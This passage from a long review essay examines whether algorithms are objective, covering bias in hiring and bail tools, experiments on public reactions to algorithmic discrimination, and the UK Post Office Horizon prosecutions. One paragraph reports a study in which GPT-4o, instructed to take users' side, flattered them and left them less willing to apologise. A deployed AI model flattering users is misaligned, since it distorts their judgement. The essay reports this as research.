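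A common reply is that the program only calculates a probability and people make the decision. The maker of COMPAS describes its scores this way, as one step in an assessment that practitioners then interpret. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that stating a probability already means accepting that the probability is correct. His critics answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting anything. Johnson leaves this part of the dispute open, but points to evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings.

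The reply is somewhat convincing for a program that reports only a probability, although a developer still had to choose which outcome the probability refers to. It is much less convincing for a program that rejects applicants, lists the top ten or writes that a candidate is "not a good fit", because such a program has a built-in cut-off.

The most recent response, Sterkenburg's December 2025 draft *Values in Machine Learning*, argues that some of Johnson's steps are too quick. Sterkenburg says it is trivial to call an algorithm value-laden just because someone's values led them to start the project. He also says engineers often have good reasons for their choices that have nothing to do with politics or ethics, such as evidence that one method makes fewer mistakes on new data. But he agrees that engineers can't act on those reasons without making some value judgments, so he and Johnson disagree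 mostly about how to reach the conclusion. His point is still a useful corrective, because a choice that involves values isn't necessarily arbitrary, and some models are better than others.

### "The model only mirrors reality"

The strongest defence of a stereotyped output is that it's true. According to the University of Bath, about 77% of US computer programmers were men when Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published their study of word embeddings. On this view, a system that links programming with men has learned a fact, and anyone who objects should object to the state of the world instead.

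The defence that a language model only mirrors reality can't excuse output that doesn't match the facts, and the output often doesn't. The associations in the Google News embedding matched people's stereotypes more closely than they matched the workforce. The versions of OLMo 3 that Gadhia and colleagues tested erred in the other direction, giving most occupations a larger share of women than labour statistics do.

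Better training might make a model reflect the world accurately, but its output could still misrepresent a particular case. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". At the time of the study, Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she is a nurse". Even if most doctors were men, the Turkish sentence didn't specify this doctor's sex, so the translation added a guess and presented it as part of what the writer had said.

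In hiring, the employer usually knows much more about the person. Suppose a man and a woman apply for a programming job with the same experience and the same score on a good coding test. The 77% figure is the share of such jobs that men hold now. It doesn't measure how well the women who apply can program, and all the women in the other 23% could be excellent. A different statistic, such as a real difference in average skill between male and female applicants, could in principle improve a prediction if the test were unreliable. But any group average can add less as the employer learns more about the two applicants themselves.

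A record of past practice also can't serve as a standard for future decisions without further argument. A company's files can show whom it hired, but the employer wants to know whom it should hire. Weerts and colleagues point out that when sex and past success are correlated in a dataset, the data alone can't show whether managers were prejudiced or the women had fewer chances to gain the skills. A model that accurately reflected the data would reproduce the pattern in either case.

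Some facts also change with the decisions that people base on them. As Weerts and colleagues note, data on job seekers' prospects reflects the help those people received at the time. If an employment service gives training to a group that it used to neglect, the group's chances may improve, which would make the old predictions wrong. The "real chances" in the Austrian agency's reply were therefore partly a result of earlier policy, and an agency that allocates training can't treat them as independent of its own decisions.

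This doesn't mean developers should delete every uncomfortable association. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, proposed treating biases as part of the language and having an explicit way to decide which of them a system may act on. A historian might want a model that knows how newspapers wrote about women in 1950, but an employer wouldn't want it to use those associations to choose staff.

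### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

Some philosophers think a belief about a person can wrong them even when the evidence supports it. In a much-discussed case, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman mistook him for staff and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other Black people in the building may well have worked there, so her guess could have been statistically reasonable. Rima Basu argues that a belief like this can itself wrong a person. Others defend moral encroachment, the view that people need stronger evidence for a belief about someone if a mistake would do moral harm.

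Other philosophers reply that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence, and that only acting on it can wrong anyone. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a broader defence of generalising in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that even supposedly individual assessments rely on generalisations. A coding test, for example, is useful only because people with high scores have usually done well. But Schauer accepted that a society can have good reasons to avoid some generalisations, such as racial ones, even when they are accurate.

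For automated decisions, the dispute about beliefs matters less than it seems, because rejecting an applicant is an action on either view. Schauer's argument does show that "it judged me by a group average" isn't a sufficient objection, since every prediction does that in some way. A rejected applicant also needs to explain why this particular generalisation is unfair.

The history of a correlation can be one reason a computed result isn't objective. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* considers an imaginary program, SUNDIAL, that wrongly flags Black people as risky more often than white people because knowing about the law correlates with being Black in its data. In one version of the story, the correlation exists because racist policing targeted schools with mostly Black pupils. In the other, it arose by chance in an unlucky sample. The article argues that the first may be wrongful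 discrimination and that the second plausibly isn't, though it may still be unfair. The program's calculations could be the same in both versions, so inspecting them wouldn't settle whether the discrimination was wrongful.

### Compared with human judges

Most of these objections apply to people too. A recruiter also generalises from past cases and has a cut-off, though she may never have put a number on it. The mathematical conflict between standards of fairness affects her decisions as much as a program's. It would be unreasonable to reject an algorithm for failing a test that the recruiter would also fail.

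Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to find. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one candidate, and may give a respectable reason afterwards. An investigator can examine a program's training data and the outcome it was trained to predict, or run a matched-pair test on it without sending fictitious applications to real employers.

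Software may also make better decisions than judges. In a separate study of bail decisions in New York City, a team that included Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce the number of defendants in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These results came from a simulation, so the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and a real court might not follow the algorithm's advice.

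The advantage in auditing a program depends on access. Kleinberg and his co-authors say the law would have to require companies to keep the necessary records, and an outsider who can't see or run the program may learn no more from it than from a recruiter. Fixing a program isn't always simple, as Amazon's engineers found when they edited their tool. A flaw in one widely used program can also affect applicants at many companies, whereas prejudices differ from one recruiter to another.

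### A gap between groups isn't proof of bias

Critics of algorithms sometimes make the opposite mistake by treating any difference between groups as proof of bias. If one group has a lower average score on a fair test of typing speed, it may have had less practice. The gap could be a reason to offer lessons, but it wouldn't show that the test was faulty.

One way to check a result for bias is to compare people who are alike in every recorded respect, but this can hide a bias as well as rule one out. At Duke Power, comparing Black and white employees who all had diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller, because the diploma rule was itself a source of the gap.

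Jung and colleagues propose comparing people who are equally likely to have the quality that matters for the decision. They tested the method on police officers' decisions to frisk pedestrians for weapons, using 2.2 million stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. The table shows how much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic people than white people.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
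|---|---|
| Everyone whom officers stopped | 13 to 14 |
| People alike in everything that officers recorded | 3 to 4 |
| People equally likely to be carrying a weapon | About 15 |

The second comparison gives a small gap because it treats reasons such as "furtive movements" as legitimate. Officers recorded these reasons more often for some racial groups than for others, but the reasons were poor predictors of a weapon. The third comparison counts a reason only to the extent that it predicts a weapon. Its gap is even larger than the raw gap because the white people officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

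The method depends on good estimates of risk, but the researchers knew whether people had weapons only if officers had frisked them. They calculated that large gaps would remain even if their estimates were off by half the average rate at which frisks found weapons. If an employer has a trustworthy measure of good work, an auditor could use the same approach on a hiring program by comparing men and women who are equally likely to do the job well. Any remaining gap would be unjustified by that measure, but it wouldn't prove that anyone intended it.

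## Do people see algorithms as objective, and do they act on it?

People tend to think that an algorithm is less prejudiced than a human, but they don't usually think it is fairer. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people go easier on an organisation when its algorithm discriminates. In most of these experiments, everyone reads about the same decision, but some participants read that a person made it and the rest that an algorithm did, so a difference in their reactions must come from who or what they think made the decision. Participants usually give their reactions in a questionnaire. Fewer experiments test what people do when a program gives them biased advice, and their results are more worrying.

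### Less outrage at an algorithm

Much of the evidence that people are lenient towards algorithms comes from eight studies by Bigman and colleagues. The first used the story modelled on Amazon's tool. Participants rated the algorithm as more objective than the personnel specialist and less motivated by prejudice (54 against 72 out of 100).

In the second study, new participants read the same story and rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. Average outrage was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. The researchers had planned for 240 participants, and with that number the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time). They then registered a plan to recruit more people and ended up with 804. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive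 more likely, but that hardly matters here because the gap in the full sample is much too clear to be explained this way. The researchers extended the sixth study in the same way, but its final gap was smaller (5.52 against 5.85 on a scale from 1 to 7), so that study is weaker evidence on its own.

Five further experiments also found less outrage at algorithms. They included stories about race and age discrimination, and a sample of about 1,500 people in the UK. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated against women, but the difference among women was smaller and only borderline significant.

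Bigman and colleagues think people react to the motive they see behind a decision. In the second study, the gap in outrage between human and algorithm disappeared once the researchers took account of how prejudiced participants thought the decision-maker was. The sixth study tested this by varying who had made the algorithm. When a company known for treating women badly had written the program, participants were about as outraged as they were at a human (5.83 against 5.85). When a company run by women had written it, outrage fell to 4.96, although the program did the same thing.

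The seventh study fits less well. Some participants read that the algorithm was "just like a human being" and developed its own tastes, while others read that it was a tool. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that the description also made people more forgiving, which cancelled out the effect of seeing more prejudice.

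None of these studies shows that people are less outraged because they think the algorithm is objective. The analysis in the second study was about prejudice, and people can believe that a program isn't prejudiced against women without believing that its scores are right. Bigman and colleagues don't call the reaction irrational. If contempt is part of what makes discrimination outrageous, it makes sense to be less outraged when there is none.

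Ignorance about technology doesn't seem to explain the lower outrage. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage was again slightly lower for an algorithm (6.16 against 6.60 out of 7). The gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI and absent among those who said they knew least.

The finding about legal blame is the most relevant to a rejected applicant, but it is easy to overstate. In the eighth study, 225 men read that women were suing the company. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its liability at 49 if an algorithm had given women low scores and 67 if a person had. But the women were suing for intentional discrimination, and the instructions explained that they had to show "intentional prejudice". Participants who rated the company less liable because they thought a program couldn't have intentions were applying the rule as written. The study didn't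 cover claims of unequal impact, which need no proof of intent.

Companies also get less credit for an algorithm's good results. In the fourth study, participants read about two companies that hired unusually many women and rated the one that used an algorithm less positively than the one that used a human specialist (42 versus 51).

### Not noticing the bias

Bigman's participants knew from the story that discrimination had occurred, but in real life people may see only that a company hires few women and have to decide for themselves whether the process was biased. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that when decisions had unequal results by gender or race, people were less likely to see them as biased if an algorithm had made them. Participants believed that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who is being judged, so it must treat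 everyone equally.

Of these findings, this one comes closest to the objectivity fallacy, because people inferred that applying the same rules to everyone meant there was no bias. People who saw less bias were more inclined to endorse stereotypes about the group that did badly, perhaps because if the process was fair, the group itself must explain the outcome. They were also less willing to act against the outcome. Members of groups that often face discrimination also saw less bias in algorithms, so experiencing prejudice doesn't necessarily protect people from this mistake.

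The effect on stereotypes may depend on how much people know about the screening. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked participants whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement was about 20 out of 100 both when an algorithm had marked women down and when a person had. The participants already knew that the screening was discriminatory, so they had less need to explain the result by supposing that women were worse at the job.

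In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated topic. People saw AI as less of a threat to women than the humans (4.5 against 5.6 out of 7 in Türkiye), although they didn't see significantly less discrimination in the report. Those who read about AI were still no less willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment than those who read about humans.

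The study couldn't really test whether AI discrimination dampens protest. Reading about human discrimination didn't make people significantly more willing to act than reading about farming or the service industry did, so there was no significant increase for AI to reduce.

Some people call a chatbot objective even when it has instructions to take a side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, which were instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the version that took their side became more convinced they were right, and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, than people who talked to the critical version.

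Participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair", and its guidance as "free from bias". However, people mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI did not flatter them, so flattery didn't make it seem more objective. The result is still troubling because the instructions had fixed the chatbot's attitude before anyone explained their side of the conflict. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people would have found a friend's advice less objective.

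### Harsher judgments of algorithms

Other experiments found harsher judgements. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans for the research organisation RAND. Everyone read two stories. In one, a very well qualified applicant sends in a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. In the other, an unemployed person is entitled to benefits, but the state agency flags the application as possible fraud and refuses it. Something similar happened in Michigan, where a system called MiDAS produced thousands of false findings of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

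For each story, Treyger and colleagues randomly assigned survey respondents to a version in which either an algorithm or human staff made the decision. Respondents were more likely to call the process unfair, error-prone and opaque when an algorithm had made the decision. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action. This counts against the worry that people will give up on challenging a decision because a computer made it.

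The researchers also found that white non-Hispanic respondents penalised algorithms more heavily than other respondents did for unfairness, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. This may be surprising, since biased algorithms have often harmed minorities. Minority respondents may also have had more experience of unfair decisions by people, which would make the human alternative less attractive, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

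Treyger and colleagues deliberately left any sign of discrimination out of both stories, because real applicants seldom learn why an employer rejected them. The survey is therefore good evidence that people don't automatically accept an unfavourable decision from a computer, but it provides little evidence of how they react to a biased one. It also measured what people said they would do, and suing an employer takes far more effort than answering a survey question.

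Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, did include biased predictions. Their participants looked at a series of loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Some participants read that a statistical model had made the predictions, and others read that a human analyst had. In half of the conditions, the predictions were biased against women.

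Participants rated the same predictions as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret when they thought a model, rather than a person, had made them. The gap appeared as soon as they saw one mistake, and it widened when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased algorithm, which is evidence against the idea that people assume machines are neutral.

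Organisations may not escape blame for discrimination by automating their decisions. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people that compared reactions to discrimination by algorithms and by humans in public services. People held the public body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. They held it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one from an outside supplier, so a public body may be able to reduce the blame it receives by buying the software.

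In their third study, Bigman and colleagues also found no leniency towards the company. Before reading about discrimination, participants were more outraged at a company that screened résumés with an algorithm than at one that used a person (24 against 11 out of 100). After they learned that the screening had discriminated against women, outrage rose to 65 and 60, which did not differ significantly. Outrage rose less at the company that used the algorithm, but only because it started higher.

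People can also notice bias in an algorithm that they overlook in themselves. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports experiments in which participants made decisions and then judged algorithms trained on those decisions. They saw more age, gender or racial bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical and the researchers gave them an incentive to answer honestly. They were also more likely to correct a decision for bias if they thought an algorithm had made it.

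Participants saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in the algorithm's, so this doesn't mean that people find algorithms more biased than humans in general. They seem to have made an exception for themselves, and those most prone to think themselves less biased than others were the most likely to do so. The finding still contradicts a simple version of the idea that people see algorithms as objective, in which they fail to notice a human bias once a machine is involved.

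### Unprejudiced but unfair

Distinguishing prejudice from fairness resolves some of the disagreement. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked the same participants about both.

| Rating out of 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How much prejudice motivated the decision-maker | 62 | 69 |
| How acceptable it is for the decision-maker to screen résumés | 57 | 73 |
| How fair the hiring process was, after the discrimination | 18 | 20 |

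People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, but they were less willing to let it do the job, and they found the biased process about equally unfair in both cases. Similarly, respondents to the RAND survey judged algorithms more harshly on fairness, accuracy and transparency, but not consistently on bias. A rejected applicant could think that the software isn't biased against women and still object that it can't properly assess an unusual career.

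The distinction doesn't explain why Mok's participants were harsher on a biased algorithm while Bonezzi and Ostinelli's were less likely to see a bias. One possible reason is that Mok's participants could watch the algorithm make particular mistakes about particular women. With a difference in hiring rates, people have to guess whether it comes from bias or from the applicants' qualifications. Mok and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more sensitive to a program's mistakes than to a person's. If this explanation is right, people may trust an algorithm until they catch it making a mistake, and then judge it more severely. Job applicants rarely see how the software treated anyone else, so they would have little chance to catch a mistake. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly.

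The type of organisation could matter too. People usually can't switch benefits agencies the way they can avoid a company they dislike, so they may expect public officials to answer for the tools they use. This could help explain why the Dutch participants were no more lenient towards algorithms. It can't be the whole explanation, because respondents in the RAND survey also had no special tolerance for algorithms when a job applicant was dealing with an employer.

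Most participants were also judging something that had happened to someone else. An observer can ask whether the company did wrong, but the person affected also has to decide whether a human would have treated her any better.

### When the human might be prejudiced

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced personnel manager would assess them and one where an AI program would. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial (4.2 on a scale from −10, where the human is more impartial, to +10, where the AI is), but 76.7% preferred the human.

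They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job that way. One participant said the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". People find impartiality less attractive when they hope to benefit from favouritism themselves than when they expect others to.

In a second experiment, with 369 people, the human decision-maker preferred certain kinds of people. Participants read that this preference would help them, that it would hurt them, or that they couldn't know which. What they read strongly affected how many chose the AI, and across the research, the usual preference for a human reversed when human bias was obvious. However, participants also read that the program had no demographic preferences, so choosing it over a biased human doesn't show that they would assume a real program was unbiased.

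Whether women prefer to be evaluated by an algorithm seems to depend on whether the alternative is a man or a woman. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three studies with a total of 1,107 participants. In the first, unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their employment chances. They were more likely to choose the algorithm if the person was a man. The pattern was the same when women imagined applying for a job or seeking to advance their careers.

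Pethig and Kroenung explain this with what they call relative algorithmic objectivity, which is how objective the algorithm seems compared with the human alternative. Suppose a woman rates an algorithm's objectivity at 5 out of 10. She might prefer it to a man she rates at 3 but avoid it if the alternative is a woman she rates at 7, even though her opinion of the algorithm is the same in both cases.

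Someone who thinks an algorithm is mediocre but still better than a prejudiced manager isn't committing the objectivity fallacy, because she isn't assuming that computed results are neutral, and she may well be right. The first study by Bigman and colleagues can be read in the same way, since the algorithm's objectivity score of 51 out of 100 looked high mainly because the human's was 25. Preferring the algorithm can still be a mistake if it learned from the decisions of similarly prejudiced managers. Pethig and Kroenung give the example of the Austrian employment service, whose algorithm predicted lower chances of finding work for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics.

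### Following biased recommendations

People's opinions of algorithms may matter less than what they do when given a recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore picked either both white men and one of the other two qualified candidates, or one white man and both of the others.

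Everyone first did the task without recommendations, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate bias matched what the researchers measured in three search models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier work. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

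| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Probability that participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without biased advice, participants showed no preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted only a little and followed the advice about 90% of the time, whichever group it favored. For low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased advice about 85% of the time.

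The disadvantage to non-white candidates is serious, but smaller than the 90% figure might suggest. Even someone who always followed the AI had to give the third interview to a candidate it hadn't recommended. If participants choose more white candidates 90% of the time, each white candidate has about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%. Without the AI, each of the four would have about a 75% chance.

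Participants who doubted the AI were sometimes still influenced by its advice. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, advice that favoured only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs lowered the probability of choosing more white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations weren't important to them, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4 points on average when it fitted racial stereotypes about status, but by 49 points when it went against them. It's unclear why. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after finishing the task.

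People's own prejudices didn't explain how closely they followed the AI. Neither their scores on an implicit association test nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped to predict their choices, and nor did their hiring experience. Taking the test before choosing seemed to make people about 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

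The experiment probably exaggerates how much a recruiter would defer to the AI. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without picking a much worse candidate. A recruiter who saw the software pass over a much stronger candidate would have a reason to overrule it. The participants were also online volunteers with little time and no stake in who got the job. But real recruiters are often short of time too, and many shortlists contain several candidates who are hard to tell apart.

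### Why people might follow advice they doubt

Wilson's experiment doesn't show that participants thought the AI was objective. The researchers asked them about the quality and importance of its recommendations, not whether it was neutral. No group received the same advice from a human colleague, so the result may reflect how people respond to advice in general rather than to AI in particular.

People can follow a recommendation without thinking it is objective. They may use it to break a tie, as may have happened here. If two candidates look equally good, even someone who considers the AI only slightly better than a coin toss has a reason to take its suggestion. People may also use a recommendation to save effort. A recruiter with 300 résumés may think the software is mediocre but still start at the top of its list, then run out of time before reaching the rest.

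Or she may follow the software because it is good at predicting which applicants her managers will like, even if she suspects the managers prefer men.

People may also follow an algorithm because they fear being blamed if they don't. A recruiter who overrules the software has to explain herself if the new employee does badly, but if she follows it she can point to the score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way in two experiments about judges who use algorithmic advice. Across three representative US samples, they found no support for the blame patterns they had expected, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. But a judge or recruiter might still fear being blamed for ignoring the software, and an employer may be less forgiving than the public.

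A reviewer may also fail to notice the bias. Each participant in Wilson's experiment saw only one set of severely biased recommendations. The AI recommended two qualified men, and neither recommendation looked wrong on its own. To recognise the bias, a participant would have had to think about who was missing. Some laws treat human review as a safeguard, but it is weak protection if the reviewer sees one shortlist at a time.

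In the experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, people corrected more bias when they attributed decisions to an algorithm than when they thought of them as their own. An employer might therefore help a recruiter correct her bias by showing her past choices to her as the output of a program trained on her decisions. Ordinary human review may have the opposite effect, because once she approves the software's shortlist it becomes her own decision, and she may then find its bias harder to see.

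## What makes an automated decision hard to contest?

A person can distrust a hiring program completely and still have no way to challenge its decision. To contest an automated decision, she usually needs four things:

1. to know that software made or shaped the decision
2. to get the reasons, including the information about her that the software used
3. to show that the information, the program or the way people used it was wrong
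4. to reach someone who has the power to change the result and is willing to use it

If any of these is missing, the decision will probably stand, even if nobody involved thinks computers are objective.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose Maria applies online for a job managing a warehouse. Two days later, the company emails her that it has chosen other candidates. A recruiter may have read her résumé, a program may have discarded it, or a program may have ranked it 140th and a recruiter read only the top 50. The email would be the same in each case, so Maria doesn't know whether there is an automated decision to contest.

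If Maria finds out that a program assessed her résumé, she can ask for reasons. The recruiter may have only a score from an outside supplier to give her. But if he passes on a comment that she has never managed staff, she can see that the program missed the 12 people she managed in her last job, perhaps because of her résumé's layout. She can catch this kind of mistake because she knows her own career.

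A bias against women is much harder for her to catch. Suppose the program passes 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. Without the bias it would still reject 70 of every 100 women, and with the bias it rejects 76. If the bias never helps a woman, only 6 of those 76 lost their chance because of it, and Maria can't tell whether she is one of them. Her rejection is also very weak evidence that the program is biased at all. If she started out thinking that this bias and no bias were equally likely, the rejection should raise her estimate from 50% to only 52%:

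$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.76}{0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.70} = 0.52$$

Maria could apply again under a man's name, but she would probably learn nothing. In Gao and colleagues' matched-pair test, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same decision in 94% of pairs. Even if Maria's two applications got different answers, that could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size with an ordinary statistical test, she would need results for about 850 men and 850 women with similar qualifications. The employer or its supplier may have that many records, but she has only her own.

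Even if the applicant gets past these obstacles and asks the recruiter to reconsider, he may look at the score again and agree with it. Similarly, participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment usually followed biased advice.

### Five obstacles

Several obstacles could have stopped Maria. A court or official may presume that the computer is right. The program may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. The organisation may have no procedure for correcting a result. An official who could overrule the score may defer to it. A belief that the program is objective can contribute to the presumption and the deference, but it has little to do with trade secrets or the lack of a correction procedure.

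Four well-known disputes help distinguish these obstacles. None involved a language model, and only *State v. Loomis* raised gender as a legal issue. The disputes are evidence about how people contest computed results, not about stereotypes.

### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999, the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to account for any difference between their cash and Horizon's figures. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it took many of them to court for theft or false accounting. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) gives an estimate of 736 people prosecuted by the Post Office between 2000 and 2014. Many went to prison, and four died by suicide.

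According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*, the Post Office relied on Horizon's data to prove that actual losses had occurred. In an ordinary theft case, a court knows that something is missing and has to decide who took it, but in the Horizon cases the software's figure was often the main evidence that anything was missing.

Courts in England and Wales presume that software was working. Until its repeal in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal in 1997. Now, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it, "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.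 If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

This demand is hard for a defendant to meet because the evidence of a fault is usually inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to get that evidence without access to the system. A subpostmaster knew that a computer had produced the figure and what it was supposed to prove, but she couldn't show the error. The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted in a 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants".

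It is less clear that the presumption was the main cause of the wrongful convictions. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard 42 cases together and quashed 39 of the convictions. It held that a fair trial had been impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. According to Solicitors Journal's *Going postal*, the Post Office had failed to follow up obvious lines of enquiry and to disclose what it should have, and some of the defendants had pleaded guilty. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

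The ministry is right that a dishonest prosecutor could evade a stricter rule, but the two obstacles made each other worse. The presumption that computers work correctly meant the Post Office didn't have to open its records to prove that Horizon worked, and defendants couldn't rebut that presumption without the records the Post Office kept from them.

An older case suggests that reversing the burden of proof would not be enough. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people convicted over it, told the House of Lords that the program was faulty (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Those convictions date from the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force but had become easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's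 evidence that the tills had been working properly. The Post Office has opposed the first Capture appeal, although an influential group told it in June 2026 that there was a clear case that the convictions were unsafe (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

Subpostmasters made their breakthrough when they acted as a group. Many have said that Post Office helpline staff told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon, which left them in a similar position to Maria. In a civil case that ended in 2019, 555 claimants pooled their evidence and obtained records of known faults. The judge found that the version of Horizon used for its first decade had not been robust. The Court of Appeal relied on his findings in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

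A jury that expects computers to be right has less reason to believe a subpostmaster, so Horizon's perceived objectivity probably helped the Post Office. But in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, Payne (2025) writes that the public inquiry's first report found that bosses should have known Horizon was faulty and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least part of the trust in Horizon therefore came from the Post Office, which had a strong interest in defending it, rather than from a general belief that computers are neutral.

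### Has the presumption changed?

The presumption was still in place in the summer of 2026, despite several attempts to change it. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover results that software generates, including those from AI, but not things a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The proposal also excluded breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

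In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed abolishing the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Levitt objected that her first version was too broad. Criminal courts receive text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency every day, and requiring proof that each device worked could bring the courts to a standstill. Chakrabarti's revised version would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

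That answers much of the objection, because the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that a phone worked if both sides accepted the messages on it. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, also cited a letter from Levitt about other countries. France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authenticating such evidence. He said these countries' courts had not come to a standstill. That reasonably answers the fear that courts would stop functioning, but the letter doesn't show how often defendants in those countries expose a faulty system.

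The revised version also left a gap. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could make a case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. A court might decide that a defendant who couldn't point to a fault had no reasonable challenge, which would bring back much of the old problem.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after Levitt indicated that she would deal with the issue through court rules. On 1 May the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The draft is meant to enforce existing conditions for admitting computer records, so it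 would not abolish the presumption even if it came into force. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places the draft in the part of the rules on hearsay. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not amend that part.

### The Houston teachers

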